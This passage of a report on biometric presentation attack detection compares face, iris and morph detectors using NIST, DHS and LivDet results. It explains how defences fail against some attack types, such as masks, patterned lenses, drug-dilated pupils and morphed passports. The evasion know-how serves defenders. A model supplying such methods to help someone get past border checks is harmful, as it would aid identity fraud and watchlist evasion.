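| Near-infrared or multispectral imaging | Usually under a second | Infrared lamps and camera; a costlier sensor for longer wavelengths | People with thick make-up, or in strong sunlight |
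| Thermal imaging | Usually under a second | Thermal camera | People in glasses, or just in from cold or heat |
| Pulse detection | Several seconds | None, if the camera records steady video | People who move, or stand in flickering light |
| Challenge and response | About 20 to 40 seconds on phones | Screen or loudspeaker for the request | People who misunderstand the request or cannot carry it out |

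### Error rates for each species

NIST's evaluation is the most informative independent test of texture analysis and similar software. In January and February 2023, 45 developers submitted 82 algorithms. All 82 were designed to detect impostors, and 27 were also designed to detect people hiding their identity. NIST ran them on about 21,000 genuine presentations and 20,000 attacks. It kept this data, mostly still pictures, on its own computers. There were nine types of attack, but NIST named only three, which several developers' algorithms detected well. It withheld the others, partly to discourage developers from tuning their software to particular attacks.

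For each algorithm, Ngan and colleagues found the threshold at which it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine pictures, then counted the attacks it missed at that threshold. The table gives the results for impostor detection. The last column covers only idrnd-001, an algorithm from the American company ID R&D.

| Species | Attack pictures | Missed by the best algorithm for that species | Missed by idrnd-001 |
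|---|---|---|---|
| Print or screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0% |
| Print or screen, cropped to hide edges and hands | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 10% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 42% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% |

The detector idrnd-001 would look almost perfect to a buyer who saw only the first three rows, but its average missed-attack rate depends on the mix of attacks. The average is about 25% when all the pictures in the table are pooled and 16% when each row has equal weight. Attacks of type 4 or type 7 get past the detector 42% of the time.

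Making the detector stricter would cause too many false alarms. If idrnd-001 were set to miss only 1% of type 4 attacks, it would wrongly flag 39.5% of honest travellers. Even the best algorithm by this measure would flag 20%.

The results for cropped pictures show that some of the software relied on seeing the edges of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it. Alice-001, from Spain's Alice Biometrics, missed no prints or screens when these were visible. With cropped pictures it fell out of the top ten, where the lowest-ranked algorithms missed about 6%. A gate that sends only a tight crop of the face to its PAD software may therefore discard some of the best evidence of an attack.

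A system that misses no attacks in a test may still miss some in use. NIST reports an uncertainty of plus or minus zero for its result of zero misses on silicone masks, because it estimated the uncertainty by resampling the scores, and resampling cannot produce a miss where none occurred. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true miss rate at three divided by the number of trials. For 207 pictures that is about 1.4%, and the limit is higher if many of the pictures show the same few masks.

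The results for concealers, which watchlist operators need, are worse. The best algorithm missed 5% of silicone masks and 62% of type 4 attacks. Software that detects impostors well can also fail when it runs the developer's separate function for concealers. Cyberlink-002, from a Taiwanese developer, missed 1% of silicone masks with its impostor function and 60% of the same masks with its concealer function.

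Six of the 27 algorithms missed fewer than 2% of ordinary protective face masks, the kind that had got through Britain's e-gates, but the seventh-best missed 21% and the tenth-best 51%. NIST labels no result as make-up, so operators cannot use its figures to judge how well any product detects it.

All of these rates come from colour images of cooperative people looking at a fixed camera. Ngan and colleagues did not test depth sensors, infrared light or challenge-response checks. The products have presumably changed since 2023, but PAD is not on NIST's list of tracks open to repeated submissions, which was last updated in April 2025 (NIST, 2016).

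### What more software, video or time can buy

Combining algorithms helps when they have different weaknesses. Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four strong algorithms, again allowing 1% false alarms. For impostors, the combination missed 0.4% of type 1 attacks, compared with 7% for the best single algorithm, but it reduced the misses on type 4 only from 13% to 10%. For concealers, a slightly different group of four reduced the misses on type 4 from 62% to 26%, but it missed 15% of cropped prints and screens, compared with 6% for the best single algorithm.

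The gains may be somewhat overstated, since NIST chose algorithms that had already done well in the same evaluation. They also require more processing time. The four impostor detectors would take about 11 seconds per picture if run one after another on NIST's server, or 3.7 seconds, the time the slowest one needs, if run in parallel.

Video did not help every algorithm. NIST compared 79 videos of impostor attacks with still pictures from the same sessions. One algorithm's missed-attack rate fell from 10% to 4%, while another's rose from 1% to 4%. Each video accounts for 1.3 percentage points, so these changes amount to only a few attacks. Compression had also shrunk the files to between 1/30 and 1/50 of their original size, which tends to destroy the faint colour changes caused by a pulse. An agency that wants to use pulse detection should analyse the video before compressing it.

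DHS has also tested active systems. Its tests covered people proving their identity remotely with a phone, so the rates do not apply directly to a gate, but they show how much products differ. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reported that in the early round, the median system missed 2% of prints and screens, while one missed 88%. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack.

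The two passive systems stopped every attack but also raised too many false alarms. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* gives the limit for false alarms as 3%. One system met it on both Android phones but not on an iPhone, and the other exceeded it on all three. The same software can evidently become too strict when the camera changes, so a gate operator cannot rely on a false-alarm rate measured with other equipment.

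A newer DHS test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, covered 12 passive and six active systems. Only one passive system met the requirement for missed attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks, flagged fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. Three active systems met the requirement. One of them missed no attacks but flagged about 6% of genuine users. Another, from Idemia, missed 3.3% of attacks, flagged 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds on average.

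Vovk and colleagues want to drop requests to blink or smile because they consider them outdated and easier to get around. The DHS results give this only limited support, since half the active systems met the requirement for missed attacks and only a twelfth of the passive ones did. Each approach may also work better against different types of attack. Aware says in Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* that its active system stopped every attack in classes A and B, and that its passive system stopped every attack in class C.

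A better argument against using challenges at a gate is the time they take. If a gate handles one traveller every 15 seconds, or 240 an hour, an extra 23 seconds each would cut that to 95. The real loss would be smaller, because the 23 seconds on a phone include steps that a gate carries out anyway, but even half the extra time would cut the rate to 136 an hour.

A gate could save time by challenging only the travellers whom a passive check flags as doubtful. This would clear up some false alarms and spare officers work. It would not reduce missed attacks, because an attacker who passes the passive check is never challenged.

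### Testing attacks at Madrid-Barajas airport

An early trial at a working border produced much worse figures than the best of these. In December 2016, Ortega del Campo, Conde and colleagues tested attacks on a pilot system at Madrid-Barajas, a trial they reported in *Face Recognition-based Presentation Attack Detection in a Two-step Segregated Automated Border Control*. Travellers registered at a kiosk, which compared their faces with their passport photographs, and then went to a gate, which compared their faces with the pictures from the kiosk. The testers used genuine passports and six kinds of attack: photographs, flat masks, screens, rigid 3D masks, T-shirts with a printed face, and printed blends of two faces.

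The overall error rate was 12% at the kiosk and 21% at the gate, measured at the threshold where missed attacks and false alarms were equally frequent. At the gate, the error rate was 0% for 3D masks and 50% for printed blends, which is no better than guessing. At the kiosk, it was 0% for printed blends and 20% for photographs.

Ortega del Campo and colleagues attributed the contrast to the age of the pictures. They had made their artefacts from photographs only a few days old, which looked more like the new kiosk picture than the older passport picture. If they are right, the scores partly measured how closely an artefact resembled the reference picture, not only whether a living face was present. The team proposed that the gate compare each traveller with both pictures. That seems sensible, but it would help less against an artefact made from the passport photograph itself.

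The trial was far too small to rank the species, because at a live border the researchers could make only two to nine attempts per species at each device. One table lists 44 attacks at the kiosk, but the error rates imply 46. The pilot had not yet activated its PAD control, so these rates are based on what the scores would have allowed and don't measure the gate's actual response to an attacker.

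The Madrid team favoured strict thresholds, reasoning that an officer can quickly correct a false alarm. At the threshold they recommended for the gate, the detector would have missed 21% of attacks and flagged 14% of genuine presentations, or about 1,400 of every 10,000 travellers. Ngan and colleagues prioritise limiting false alarms at e-gates, because attacks are rare and traffic is heavy. Spare officers would make the Madrid team's approach more practical, but they would not make up for a detector that misses about a fifth of attacks even at a strict threshold.

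### An attack that mixes two faces in front of the lens

In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) presented an optical attack, developed at the University of Notre Dame, that combines two faces before the light reaches the camera. They reported that it could deceive open-source programs for face matching, presentation attack detection (PAD) and morph detection at the same time.

No live people took part. The faces presented as genuine were photographs on a laptop screen, which PAD should reject, yet the three PAD models accepted 90% to 95% of them even without the attack. The same models also accepted most of the attack pictures, but this mainly showed that they were bad at recognising screens. Matching was also less successful than the headline result suggests. At a false match rate of 1%, at least a hundred times looser than the rates mentioned for Britain's replacement algorithm,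 no model matched more than about 7% of the frames to the intended person.

An officer watching the gate would have had a good chance of noticing the attack, because it needs equipment between the face and the camera. A depth sensor should have detected the flat laptop screen used in the experiment, but it might not stop a live attacker, whose real head would have the right shape. Comparing the colour picture with a near-infrared one looks more promising, because the face added by a screen would largely disappear in near-infrared light while the attacker's own face would remain. Fitzsimmons and Czajka used neither a depth sensor nor a near-infrared camera.

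## Detecting disguised, dilated and artificial eyes at the iris camera

An iris camera lights the eye with near-infrared lamps, which also give it a defence that most face cameras lack. Designers chose this light because melanin, the pigment that makes eyes brown, absorbs most visible light but much less near-infrared. A dark iris that looks almost uniform in a colour photograph therefore shows its ridges and pits nearly as clearly as a blue one. In the grey image, the pupil appears as a black disc because light that enters it rarely returns towards the lens. The lamps leave small bright reflections on the cornea, the clear front of the eye.

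The recognition software can make a code from almost anything that has a dark disc inside a textured ring, including a printed eye or a glass one. Presentation attack detection (PAD) has to check whether the ring is living, uncovered tissue.

### Attack species

A patterned contact lens has an opaque design printed in a ring around a clear centre. The design covers part of the wearer's iris, so the iris code is computed from both the print and the visible iris, and it no longer resembles the wearer's record. This can help someone evade a watchlist, but many people wear such lenses just for their looks. Imitating a particular person would be much harder, because the lens would have to carry that person's iris pattern and sit at the right angle on the eye.

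Prints and displays are better suited to imitation because they can show a copy of an enrolled person's iris. An ordinary screen looks dark to an iris camera, but electronic paper reflects the camera's lamps much as a print does. These attacks can work. Czajka and Bowyer (2018) note in *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* that the first public competition used only prints that had already deceived a commercial system.

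Das, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)*, add creating an invented identity at enrolment to the motives of imitation and concealment. If someone wears patterned lenses when the police record her irises for a watchlist, her bare eyes will not match that record later. Enrolment stations therefore need PAD as much as border posts do.

Computer-generated irises do not come from any real person, and blended irises combine two people's features so that either person may match. Both begin as image files, so an attacker has to print or display the image, insert it behind the camera (an injection attack) or get it into the database. In *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)*, Tinsley, Purnapatra and colleagues (2023) expect generated images to be used mainly in injection attacks.

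| Species | Main purpose | What it changes in the near-infrared image |
|---|---|---|
| Patterned contact lens | Hides the wearer | Printed dots or lines lie over the iris, with an inner edge that stays still when the pupil moves |
| Drug-dilated pupil | Hides the traveller | The iris shrinks to a narrow ring and does not react to light |
| Print or display | Imitates an enrolled person | The surface is flat, the pupil is frozen, and printing dots or pixels may show |
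| Artificial eye | Hides the traveller, or creates a false record | The pupil is frozen and the texture often too simple or too regular |
| Computer-generated iris | Creates a person who does not exist | Faults may appear in the texture, pupil outline or eyelashes |
| Blended iris | Lets two people match one record | The texture may keep traces of the blending software |

### Eye drops in the United Arab Emirates

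Some people expelled from the Emirates used eye drops before the iris check when they returned, the same kind that eye doctors use to widen the pupil before examining the retina. The widened pupil made the watchlist search fail, and simple geometry explains much of the effect.

Suppose the iris has a radius of 100 pixels in the image. If the pupil's radius is 40 pixels, the ring of visible tissue is 60 pixels wide. If the pupil's radius grows to 70 pixels, the ring is only 30 pixels wide, and its area falls from 84% of the disc to 51%. The software stretches both rings onto the same grid, which corrects for ordinary changes in pupil size. But the tissue bunches and folds as the pupil opens instead of shrinking evenly, so the codes from the two images disagree in more places, and the distance between them can cross the match threshold.

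The police changed the system to reject any capture in which the pupil's radius exceeded 60% of the iris's radius, and to show the ratio on the operator's screen. According to Al-Raisi and Al-Khouri, the operator then shone a pocket torch into the eye. If the pupil did not move, the traveller had most likely used drops and had to undergo a second check within two days, once the drops had worn off.

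The main benefit of this change was that the system now rejected images of dilated eyes and showed the operator the measured dilation, where before it had returned only "no match". The measurement took almost no extra computation, because the software already had to find both edges of the iris.

The follow-up steps allowed for innocent causes of wide pupils. Pupils also widen in a dark hall, but a healthy pupil shrinks when a torch shines on it. A traveller whose eye doctor had dilated her pupils the day before would fail the torch test, then pass the second check because her irises were not on the list. An expellee who returned for the second check with normal pupils would match the list. Using drops again before that check would not help, as long as staff never cleared anyone without a usable image.

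Injury, surgery and some medicines can stop a pupil reacting to a torch, just as drops do, and the torch test cannot distinguish between these causes. A few of these conditions are permanent, so waiting two days will not help in those cases. When the pupil is unlikely to recover, an agency should treat the failed test as an inability to check the iris and use another method, such as fingerprints or a face search. A doctor's letter can justify courteous treatment, but it should not replace the second check, since an expellee could also have had a genuine eye examination.

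The number of travellers who need a second check may be manageable. If one honest traveller in 1,000 had dilated pupils, the Emirates' 7,405 daily searches would lead to about seven second checks a day. The police would also learn from each check whether the traveller was on the list, so they could work out what proportion of alarms were genuine. Few detection methods can be checked so clearly or so soon. However, Al-Raisi and Al-Khouri do not explain where travellers waited, and an agency that lets them enter the country before the second check has to make sure that they come back.

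They also do not give the number of people who failed the ratio test, failed the torch test or matched at the second check. Abu Dhabi Police's newspaper-style announcement, *Iris scanner blocks 62,000 illegals* (2006), mentions only that "a lot of people" had tried drops. It reports an average of 126 expellees caught a day in the first quarter of 2006, up from 90 to 95 a day the year before. The new check may have contributed to the rise, but the watchlist was also growing, and the announcement does not separate the two causes.

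Nobody knows how many people evaded the system with eye drops before the change, because misses in a watchlist system go unreported, as Al-Raisi and Al-Khouri admitted. If the system had stored the pupil ratio for every capture, the police could have listed past arrivals with ratios above 60% and reviewed them.

The 60% limit also needs checking at other sites, because an eye with a pupil ratio just below it may match less reliably than one with a small pupil. An operator can group genuine comparisons by pupil ratio and see where the false non-match rate begins to rise. If it begins to rise well below 60%, the limit is too loose for that camera and algorithm.

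### Texture, surface shape and pupil response

The Emirates also tested novelty contact lenses, and the system rejected them because it found no human iris pattern. Al-Raisi and Al-Khouri do not give the number of tests or lens types. Later results were less encouraging. Czajka and Bowyer report that even in the first public competition, in 2013, detectors had more trouble with patterned lenses than with prints.

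Most detectors check for unnatural texture. One older method, which the University of Notre Dame entered as a comparison program in 2020, passes a set of small filters over the image. Each filter responds to a different local pattern, and the program records a one wherever the response is positive and a zero elsewhere. Eight filters give each pixel eight bits, or a number from 0 to 255. The program counts how often each number occurs, and classifiers compare these counts with those from example images of bare irises and patterned lenses, whose printed dots produce some numbers much more often than natural tissue does.

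Neural networks learn their own filters from examples and usually do better on familiar attacks. Either approach needs only one ordinary iris image, so an agency can add it to existing cameras, but both depend on the examples the developer collected. A new lens with a more finely printed pattern may produce counts that look natural.

Shape gives evidence of another kind. If a camera takes one picture with a lamp on the left and another with a lamp on the right, the brightness of a matt point is approximately

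I = ρ (n · l)

where ρ is the share of light that the point reflects, n is the direction the surface faces and l is the direction of the lamp. Comparing the left brightness L with the right brightness R removes the effect of pigment, because ρ multiplies both:

d = (L − R) / (L + R)

A bare iris is fairly flat at this scale, so d changes little between neighbouring points. A point with brightnesses of 102 and 98 gives 0.02, and its neighbour might give 0.03. The opaque print on a lens lies on a curved surface in front of the iris and casts small shadows, so one point might give 0.20 (120 and 80) and the next −0.15 (85 and 115). The detector raises an alarm when the values vary too much.

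A sheet of paper is also flat, so a print can pass this test as a bare iris. The test works best alongside texture analysis. Some cameras already have suitable lamps. The lens pictures in the 2020 competition were taken with two camera models, one with two lighting arrangements and the other with six. The eye must stay nearly still between exposures, which is easier at a desk than in a walk-through lane.

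Testing the pupil's response requires a short video and a visible light that the system can brighten. Software measures the pupil-to-iris ratio in each frame and checks that it falls shortly after the light brightens, say from 45% to 35%. The ratio does not change in a print, a glass eye or an eye dilated with drops. A patterned contact lens can pass, because the wearer's own pupil still moves behind the clear centre. The test also flags honest travellers who have prostheses or pupils that do not react, and it adds a second or two to each check.

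Some developers compare images taken at several wavelengths, because ink and tissue that look alike at one wavelength may reflect different amounts of light at another. *SpectraIrisPAD* (2025) and *WaveSpec* (2026) describe such detectors. These detectors need a camera that records the extra wavelengths, and the standard iris camera at a border post does not.

### The LivDet-Iris competitions

LivDet-Iris is the main public test series for these detectors. Clarkson University, the University of Notre Dame and Warsaw University of Technology started it in 2013, and its organisers change the attacks between editions. The table lists the winning entry in each of the first five editions. The figures up to 2020 come from Das and colleagues, and the 2023 winner is from the ranking that counted every attack image equally.

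| Year | Attacks in the test | Attacks missed | Genuine eyes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Prints and patterned lenses | 5.7% | 28.6% |
| 2015 | Prints and patterned lenses, including new brands | 5.48% | 1.68% |
| 2017 | Prints and patterned lenses, from more cameras | 14.71% | 3.36% |
| 2020 | Also electronic paper, artificial eyes and the eyes of dead people | 59.10% | 0.46% |
| 2023 | Mostly computer-generated irises | 39.22% | 35.40% |

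The numbers cannot establish that iris PAD got much worse after 2015. Accounts differ even on the 2013 figures, which Czajka and Bowyer give as 9.98% for missed attacks and 12.18% for false alarms.

Patterned lenses made up 61% of the 7,101 attack images in the 2020 test. The winning program, from a Chilean team, missed 66% of them, along with 24% of prints, 10% of displays, 26% of artificial eyes and 86% of dead eyes. The 2023 test had 832 images of physical attacks, of which 522 showed prints and only four showed patterned lenses on real eyes. If the Chilean program had kept the same error rate for each type of attack, it would have missed about 198 of those 832 images. Its overall miss rate would have fallen from 59% to 24% solely because the mix of attacks changed.

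The organisers supplied training images until 2017, but from 2020 the teams had to find their own. Only three or four teams took part in each of the first five editions, so the absence of one strong laboratory could make a whole year's results look poor. In 2020, Michigan State University provided a comparison program, outside the ranking, that missed only 2.76% of the same attacks and flagged 1.61% of genuine eyes. Its developers had trained it on a large private collection and on examples of all five attack species.

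The 2023 edition had two winners because the organisers averaged the errors in two ways. Of the 6,832 attack images, 6,000 were computer-generated. When every image counted equally, the program from Fraunhofer IGD, a German research institute, won with an average error of 37.31%. Average error is the mean of the missed-attack and false-alarm rates, and guessing gives 50%. The 300 members of the public who judged the same images had an average error of 39.68%. When every type of attack counted equally, a program from the Beijing University of Civil Engineering and Architecture won with 22.15%.

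An officer running a staffed iris camera would care mainly about the physical attacks. The winners' results on these attacks were very different, which their average errors don't show. Fraunhofer's program missed three of the 832 physical-attack images, or 0.4%. (Tinsley and colleagues' text gives 0.044%, which divides the three misses by all 6,832 attacks.) But it flagged 35.4% of genuine eyes, which would mean about 2,600 false alarms among the Emirates' 7,405 daily searches. The Beijing program would have raised about ten false alarms in the same searches, but it missed about 15% of physical attacks.

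The 2025 competition had separate tasks for several practical problems. In an announcement published by the International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR), the organisers asked how detectors would cope with recently made contact lenses and with iris images that generative models had blended from two people. Biometric Update's *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition* (2025) reports that Dermalog, a German company, came first in every evaluation and detected the new lenses with 99.99% accuracy.

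That result is remarkable, especially as the organisers had expected better printing to cause trouble for detectors trained on older lenses. It shows that software can detect advanced patterned lenses, but not that an installed system does. Dermalog also advertises the figure, but without a false-alarm rate. A buyer needs both error rates at the same threshold, as the 2023 results show.

The other two tasks remained hard. One used images captured under a payment company's working conditions, with prints, e-book readers and doll eyes. These are among the simplest objects in the series, so the difficulty presumably came more from the capture conditions than from the attacks. The other task used the blended irises. Researchers can request these images under the University of Notre Dame's *Biometrics Database Release Agreement*, so laboratories can repeat that part of the test.

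The organisers of the series have also repeatedly invited companies to submit complete systems, with cameras, for testing against physical attacks. Nobody did so in the first five editions, and Dermalog was the only participant in 2025. This gap directly affects border agencies, because the published rates describe software judging stored images and provide very little evidence about torch tests, pupil response or controlled lamps.

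### Species that the detector has never seen

The large differences between programs in the same year come mostly from their training. Among the 2023 comparison programs, one neural network trained without computer-generated irises like those in the test missed 88% to 97% of them, depending on their quality. A network of the same type, trained on images from the generators used in the test, missed no more than 0.5%.

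A detector may face types of attack it was not trained on, so researchers simulate this by leaving one type out of the training data and testing the detector on it. In *VISER*, Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026) first trained a standard network on every type, and it missed 0.7% of attacks while flagging 1% of genuine eyes. When they left out one type at a time, the network missed 55% of prints, 92% of patterned lenses and 99% of artificial eyes at the same false-alarm rate. Across all seven types, it missed an average of 78%.

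One of those categories was diseased eyes, which belong to patients, not attackers. A detector that accepts them is working properly, so counting them as misses is questionable. Without them the average is still 75%. An agency should ask whether its supplier trained the detector to reject diseased eyes, because such a detector would send people with eye conditions to secondary inspection.

Larger models have not solved the problem. In *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested five foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge collections of general pictures so that others can adapt them. The team used 81,024 near-infrared images and tested each model both unchanged and lightly retrained for iris PAD. In both versions, a small classifier on top made the decision.

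When the training data contained no patterned lenses, every model had an equal error rate of about 50%, the same as chance. With the threshold set to miss 5% of lenses, the models flagged between 84% and 96% of genuine eyes, while random guessing would flag 95%. Nine of the ten equal error rates were exactly 50.00%, which suggests that many images received identical scores, so the small differences between models are probably not meaningful.

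The models performed better on unfamiliar image collections when they had already been trained on the type of attack. On one collection from Warsaw, a retrained model had an equal error rate of 1.8%. Error rates on other collections varied, but several were below 10%. Light retraining often improved results on new collections, but it tended to make the models worse at detecting new types of attack. One model's equal error rate on unseen synthetic irises rose from 35% to 50%.

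As an explanation, Anand and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models learn to ignore fine texture, lighting and sensor noise, because these don't change whether a picture shows a cat, for example. Iris PAD depends on those details. Retraining teaches the model to recognize marks of the attacks it has seen, but a new attack may not have them.

Their test was somewhat harder than detecting a new lens at a familiar checkpoint, because when they held back a species, they also held back the genuine eyes that went with it. The models therefore faced new attacks and new genuine images together, and the unfamiliar genuine images may explain some of the failure. The better results on new collections suggest that this is not the main cause, and Dowling and colleagues found similar weaknesses with a different type of network.

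Dowling's team tried to improve the network by teaching it where people look. In an earlier study, an eye tracker had recorded the gaze of experts and non-experts as they examined iris images. The researchers turned the recordings into maps of attention and removed stray glances. During training, they penalized the network both for wrong answers and for relying on parts of the image that the examiners had not looked at. This was meant to stop it from learning accidental features of the training images.

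The best version, which used only the examiners' first impressions, reduced the average missed-attack rate from 78% to 67%. The rate fell from 55% to 19% for unseen prints and from 99% to 63% for artificial eyes, but only from 92% to 86% for patterned lenses. For prints with a patterned lens on top, it rose from 23% to 39%. Hand-drawn marks on the images gave no overall benefit. The collection had only 765 images, including 57 of artificial eyes, so the exact gains may not carry over to other data.

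Gaze training is a promising way to get more from scarce examples, but a detector that misses 86% of an unfamiliar lens type cannot protect a watchlist. Operators should therefore find out which lens brands, and from which years, the supplier used in training, and assume the detector will miss any other brand until somebody has tested it.

The Emirates' ratio limit did not have this weakness, because it measured the widening that made the attack work and so needed no examples of particular drops. Any other drug that opened the pupil as far would have triggered the same alarm. Lamps on two sides could similarly detect patterned lenses of any design, since the print has to lie in front of the iris to hide it. Agencies have good reason to ask suppliers for such a check and to insist on seeing its error rates on a working camera, because public competitions have barely begun to test one.

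## Detecting passport photographs blended from two people

An attacker who uses a morph, a photograph blended from two people's faces, wears no mask or patterned lens at the gate, so presentation attack detection (PAD) correctly reports a living, undisguised person. The deception took place earlier, perhaps years earlier, when somebody gave the morph to a passport office and the office put it in a passport that both people can travel on. The chip's digital signature is valid because the issuing state signed the data. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, guidance for agencies from the US standards institute NIST, describe such a passport as a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document.

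### Why one photograph matches two people

Suppose that the templates of two strangers' photographs are at a right angle, and that the template of their morph lies halfway between them. It is then 45 degrees from each, which gives a score of 0.71. Scores at the gate are lower, because a live picture always differs somewhat from an older photograph. If an honest traveller scores 0.70 against his own passport photograph, each of the two people would score about

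0.70 × 0.71 = 0.50

against the morph, provided that the changes since the photograph have nothing to do with the other person's face. A gate with a threshold of 0.40 would open for both. If their original photographs already had a similarity of 0.30, the score would rise to 0.56, although neither could have used the other's unaltered passport.

These numbers are invented and the geometry is simplified. Software blends pictures, not templates, so the template of a half-and-half picture may not fall exactly halfway. But the example shows why morphs can pass. Passports are often valid for ten years, so the threshold has to be low enough to match people who have aged since their photograph, and this also lets a morph match. Raising the threshold to 0.55 would stop the first morph but also turn away honest travellers with old photographs.

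The two people usually resemble each other. Ngan and Grother note that an alert official would probably question a blend of a man and a woman, but a blend of two people of the same sex and similar age and race is much harder to spot. Uwe Seidel of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office said that 30% of the features from a second person can be enough for a match, according to Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing*.

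More accurate face recognition has not solved the problem. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, an ongoing evaluation, measures the share of morphs that match both people at a threshold allowing one false match in 10,000 comparisons. In May 2026 Mei Ngan presented results for five leading developers at a workshop of the European Association for Biometrics (EAB). Over seven years their algorithms had become much better at recognising the same person in ordinary photographs, but their resistance to morphs had improved little if at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. At the same workshop, Annalisa Franco of the University of Bologna was slightly more hopeful, saying that early research shows matchers becoming more resistant, though the attacks are improving too.

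Developers train a matcher to tolerate changes in one person's face and to separate people who look different. A morph contains much of both people's faces, so it can match either of them. Matchers can also confuse close relatives. Slides that NIST presented in 2025 show two leading algorithms wrongly matching a pair of twins and a pair of sisters, at a threshold strict enough to allow fewer than one false match in two million. NIST hopes that an algorithm that can tell twins apart would also reject most morphs.

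### Known cases

In 2018 a German activist obtained a passport with a picture that merged two people, to protest the government's storage of biometric data. Criminals have since sold the method as a service. Slovenian police reported in 2021 that they had seen more than 40 morphed Slovenian passports sold to Albanians who hoped to reach Canada, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *New standard to combat AI ID morphing attacks* (2025). Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* reports that buyers could get the passport and an itinerary as a package, and that the Slovenian in the blend was the passport's rightful owner. It also reports that more than 1,000 morphed passports have been discovered across Europe.

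Surveys differ widely on how common morphs are. The EU research project iMARS questioned 20 agencies in 19 countries. Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* reported that about half had never found a morph and the rest had found between one and five, mostly without software, for a total of about 50 cases at most. At a later NIST conference, ten of 112 respondents said they had each seen more than 200 incidents in 2024, and another six said at least 50 each, which makes over 2,300 in one year. The conference respondents may have included companies that check identities online, and several may have counted the same incidents or included suspected ones.

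Christoph Busch, a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, said of the true number of cases that "no-one can answer this question". A successful morph produces a genuine passport that matches two travellers. Ngan and Grother point out that ordinary border and immigration checks uncovered the known cases, so these may be the ones in which the travellers made some other mistake.

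A suspicious photograph may not be enough to prove morphing. In *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection* (Prince), an official of Australia's Department of Home Affairs describes photographs submitted through a visa app in which the inner part of each traveller's face appeared inside the head of the same man in a yellow shirt. When one of the two source pictures included glasses, the result always had thin metal frames with the lower rims missing. The department suspected morphing but could not be certain without the original pictures. These blends were probably meant to satisfy the app's quality and matching checks, not to let two people share a document. The repeated appearance of the same man was still a useful clue, but only to a reviewer who compared many applications.

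### Traces of blending in a single photograph

Single-image morph detection (S-MAD) uses only the suspect picture, so a passport office can run it on every application. Older blending software warps two faces to a common shape and averages them. Where the shapes do not quite match, faint double edges can remain around the irises, nostrils, lips and eyebrows, and the skin may change texture or colour abruptly.

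Blending can leave some traces that the eye can't see. Every camera adds its own pattern of noise, and Busch's group looks for a mixture of two patterns where there should be one. Averaging two unrelated noise patterns of equal strength also reduces the noise to 1/√2, or about 71%, of that strength, so a blended area may be too smooth. Early detectors counted small texture patterns, as older detectors for patterned contact lenses do. *FD-MAD* (2026) instead examines how an image's detail is spread between coarse and fine scales. It combines results from different parts of the face because a blend may leave traces around the eyes but none on the forehead.

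Detectors of this kind tend to learn the marks left by particular blending software. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) reports that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The exception was a program from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of the morphs in one collection, but the university had also developed the blending method used for that collection.

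The best results have improved greatly since then, but detectors still do much worse on morphs made with unfamiliar software. In August 2025 NIST reported that the best single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs made with software they had been trained on, again at a 1% false alarm rate, but that detection could fall well below 40% for unfamiliar software. A passport office cannot control which software an applicant uses, so the lower figure is the better basis for planning.

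New blending methods keep making detection harder. Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology told the EAB workshop that morphs made with diffusion models, the type of AI behind many image generators, lack the usual flaws and are the hardest to detect, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. To be useful to an attacker, a morph must also match both people. AI-made morphs used to be worse at this, but Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Arc2Morph*, report one AI method that deceives face matchers about as well as the older blending technique does.

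Researchers are therefore trying to make detectors less dependent on examples of morphs. SelfMAD, developed at the University of Ljubljana, learns from genuine photographs to which its developers have added the kinds of marks that blending leaves, so it detects unfamiliar morphs better. Another group lightly retrained Gemma-3 12B, a general-purpose model that handles text and images. Biometric Update's *New research shows MLLMs can boost biometric morph attack detection* reports that the model's average equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where missed morphs and false alarms are equally frequent, was 14.81%. That was better than widely used detectors, but the model still misjudges about one picture in seven at that setting.

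Paper photographs cause a separate problem, because printing and scanning replace much of the fine detail. In the 2020 test, most programs classified nearly all scanned pictures as morphs, including the genuine ones, while the Bologna program missed many morphs that it had caught in digital form. Some programs also raised fewer false alarms on higher-resolution pictures but missed more morphs at the same threshold. An office that moves from scans to high-resolution digital photographs should therefore measure its error rates again, since a fall in alarms could be mistaken for an improvement even if the program is missing more morphs.

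### Comparing the passport with the traveller

Differential morph detection (D-MAD) compares the passport photograph with a second picture known to be genuine, usually the live one from the gate. One common method converts both pictures into templates, the lists of numbers used in face recognition, and gives them to a classifier trained on genuine pairs and on pairs that include a morph. The classifier can use the way the two faces differ, which the matcher reduces to a single score. This matters because aging changes a face in different ways than blending it with another person's does.

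Differential detection relies more on identity than on traces of blending, so it remains more accurate when the blending software is new. NIST reported in 2025 that the best differential detectors caught between 72% and 90% of morphs across the blending methods it tested. In May 2026, Ngan cited a leading detector that catches about 72% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 2020, the best differential program could keep its misses to 16% or less only at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

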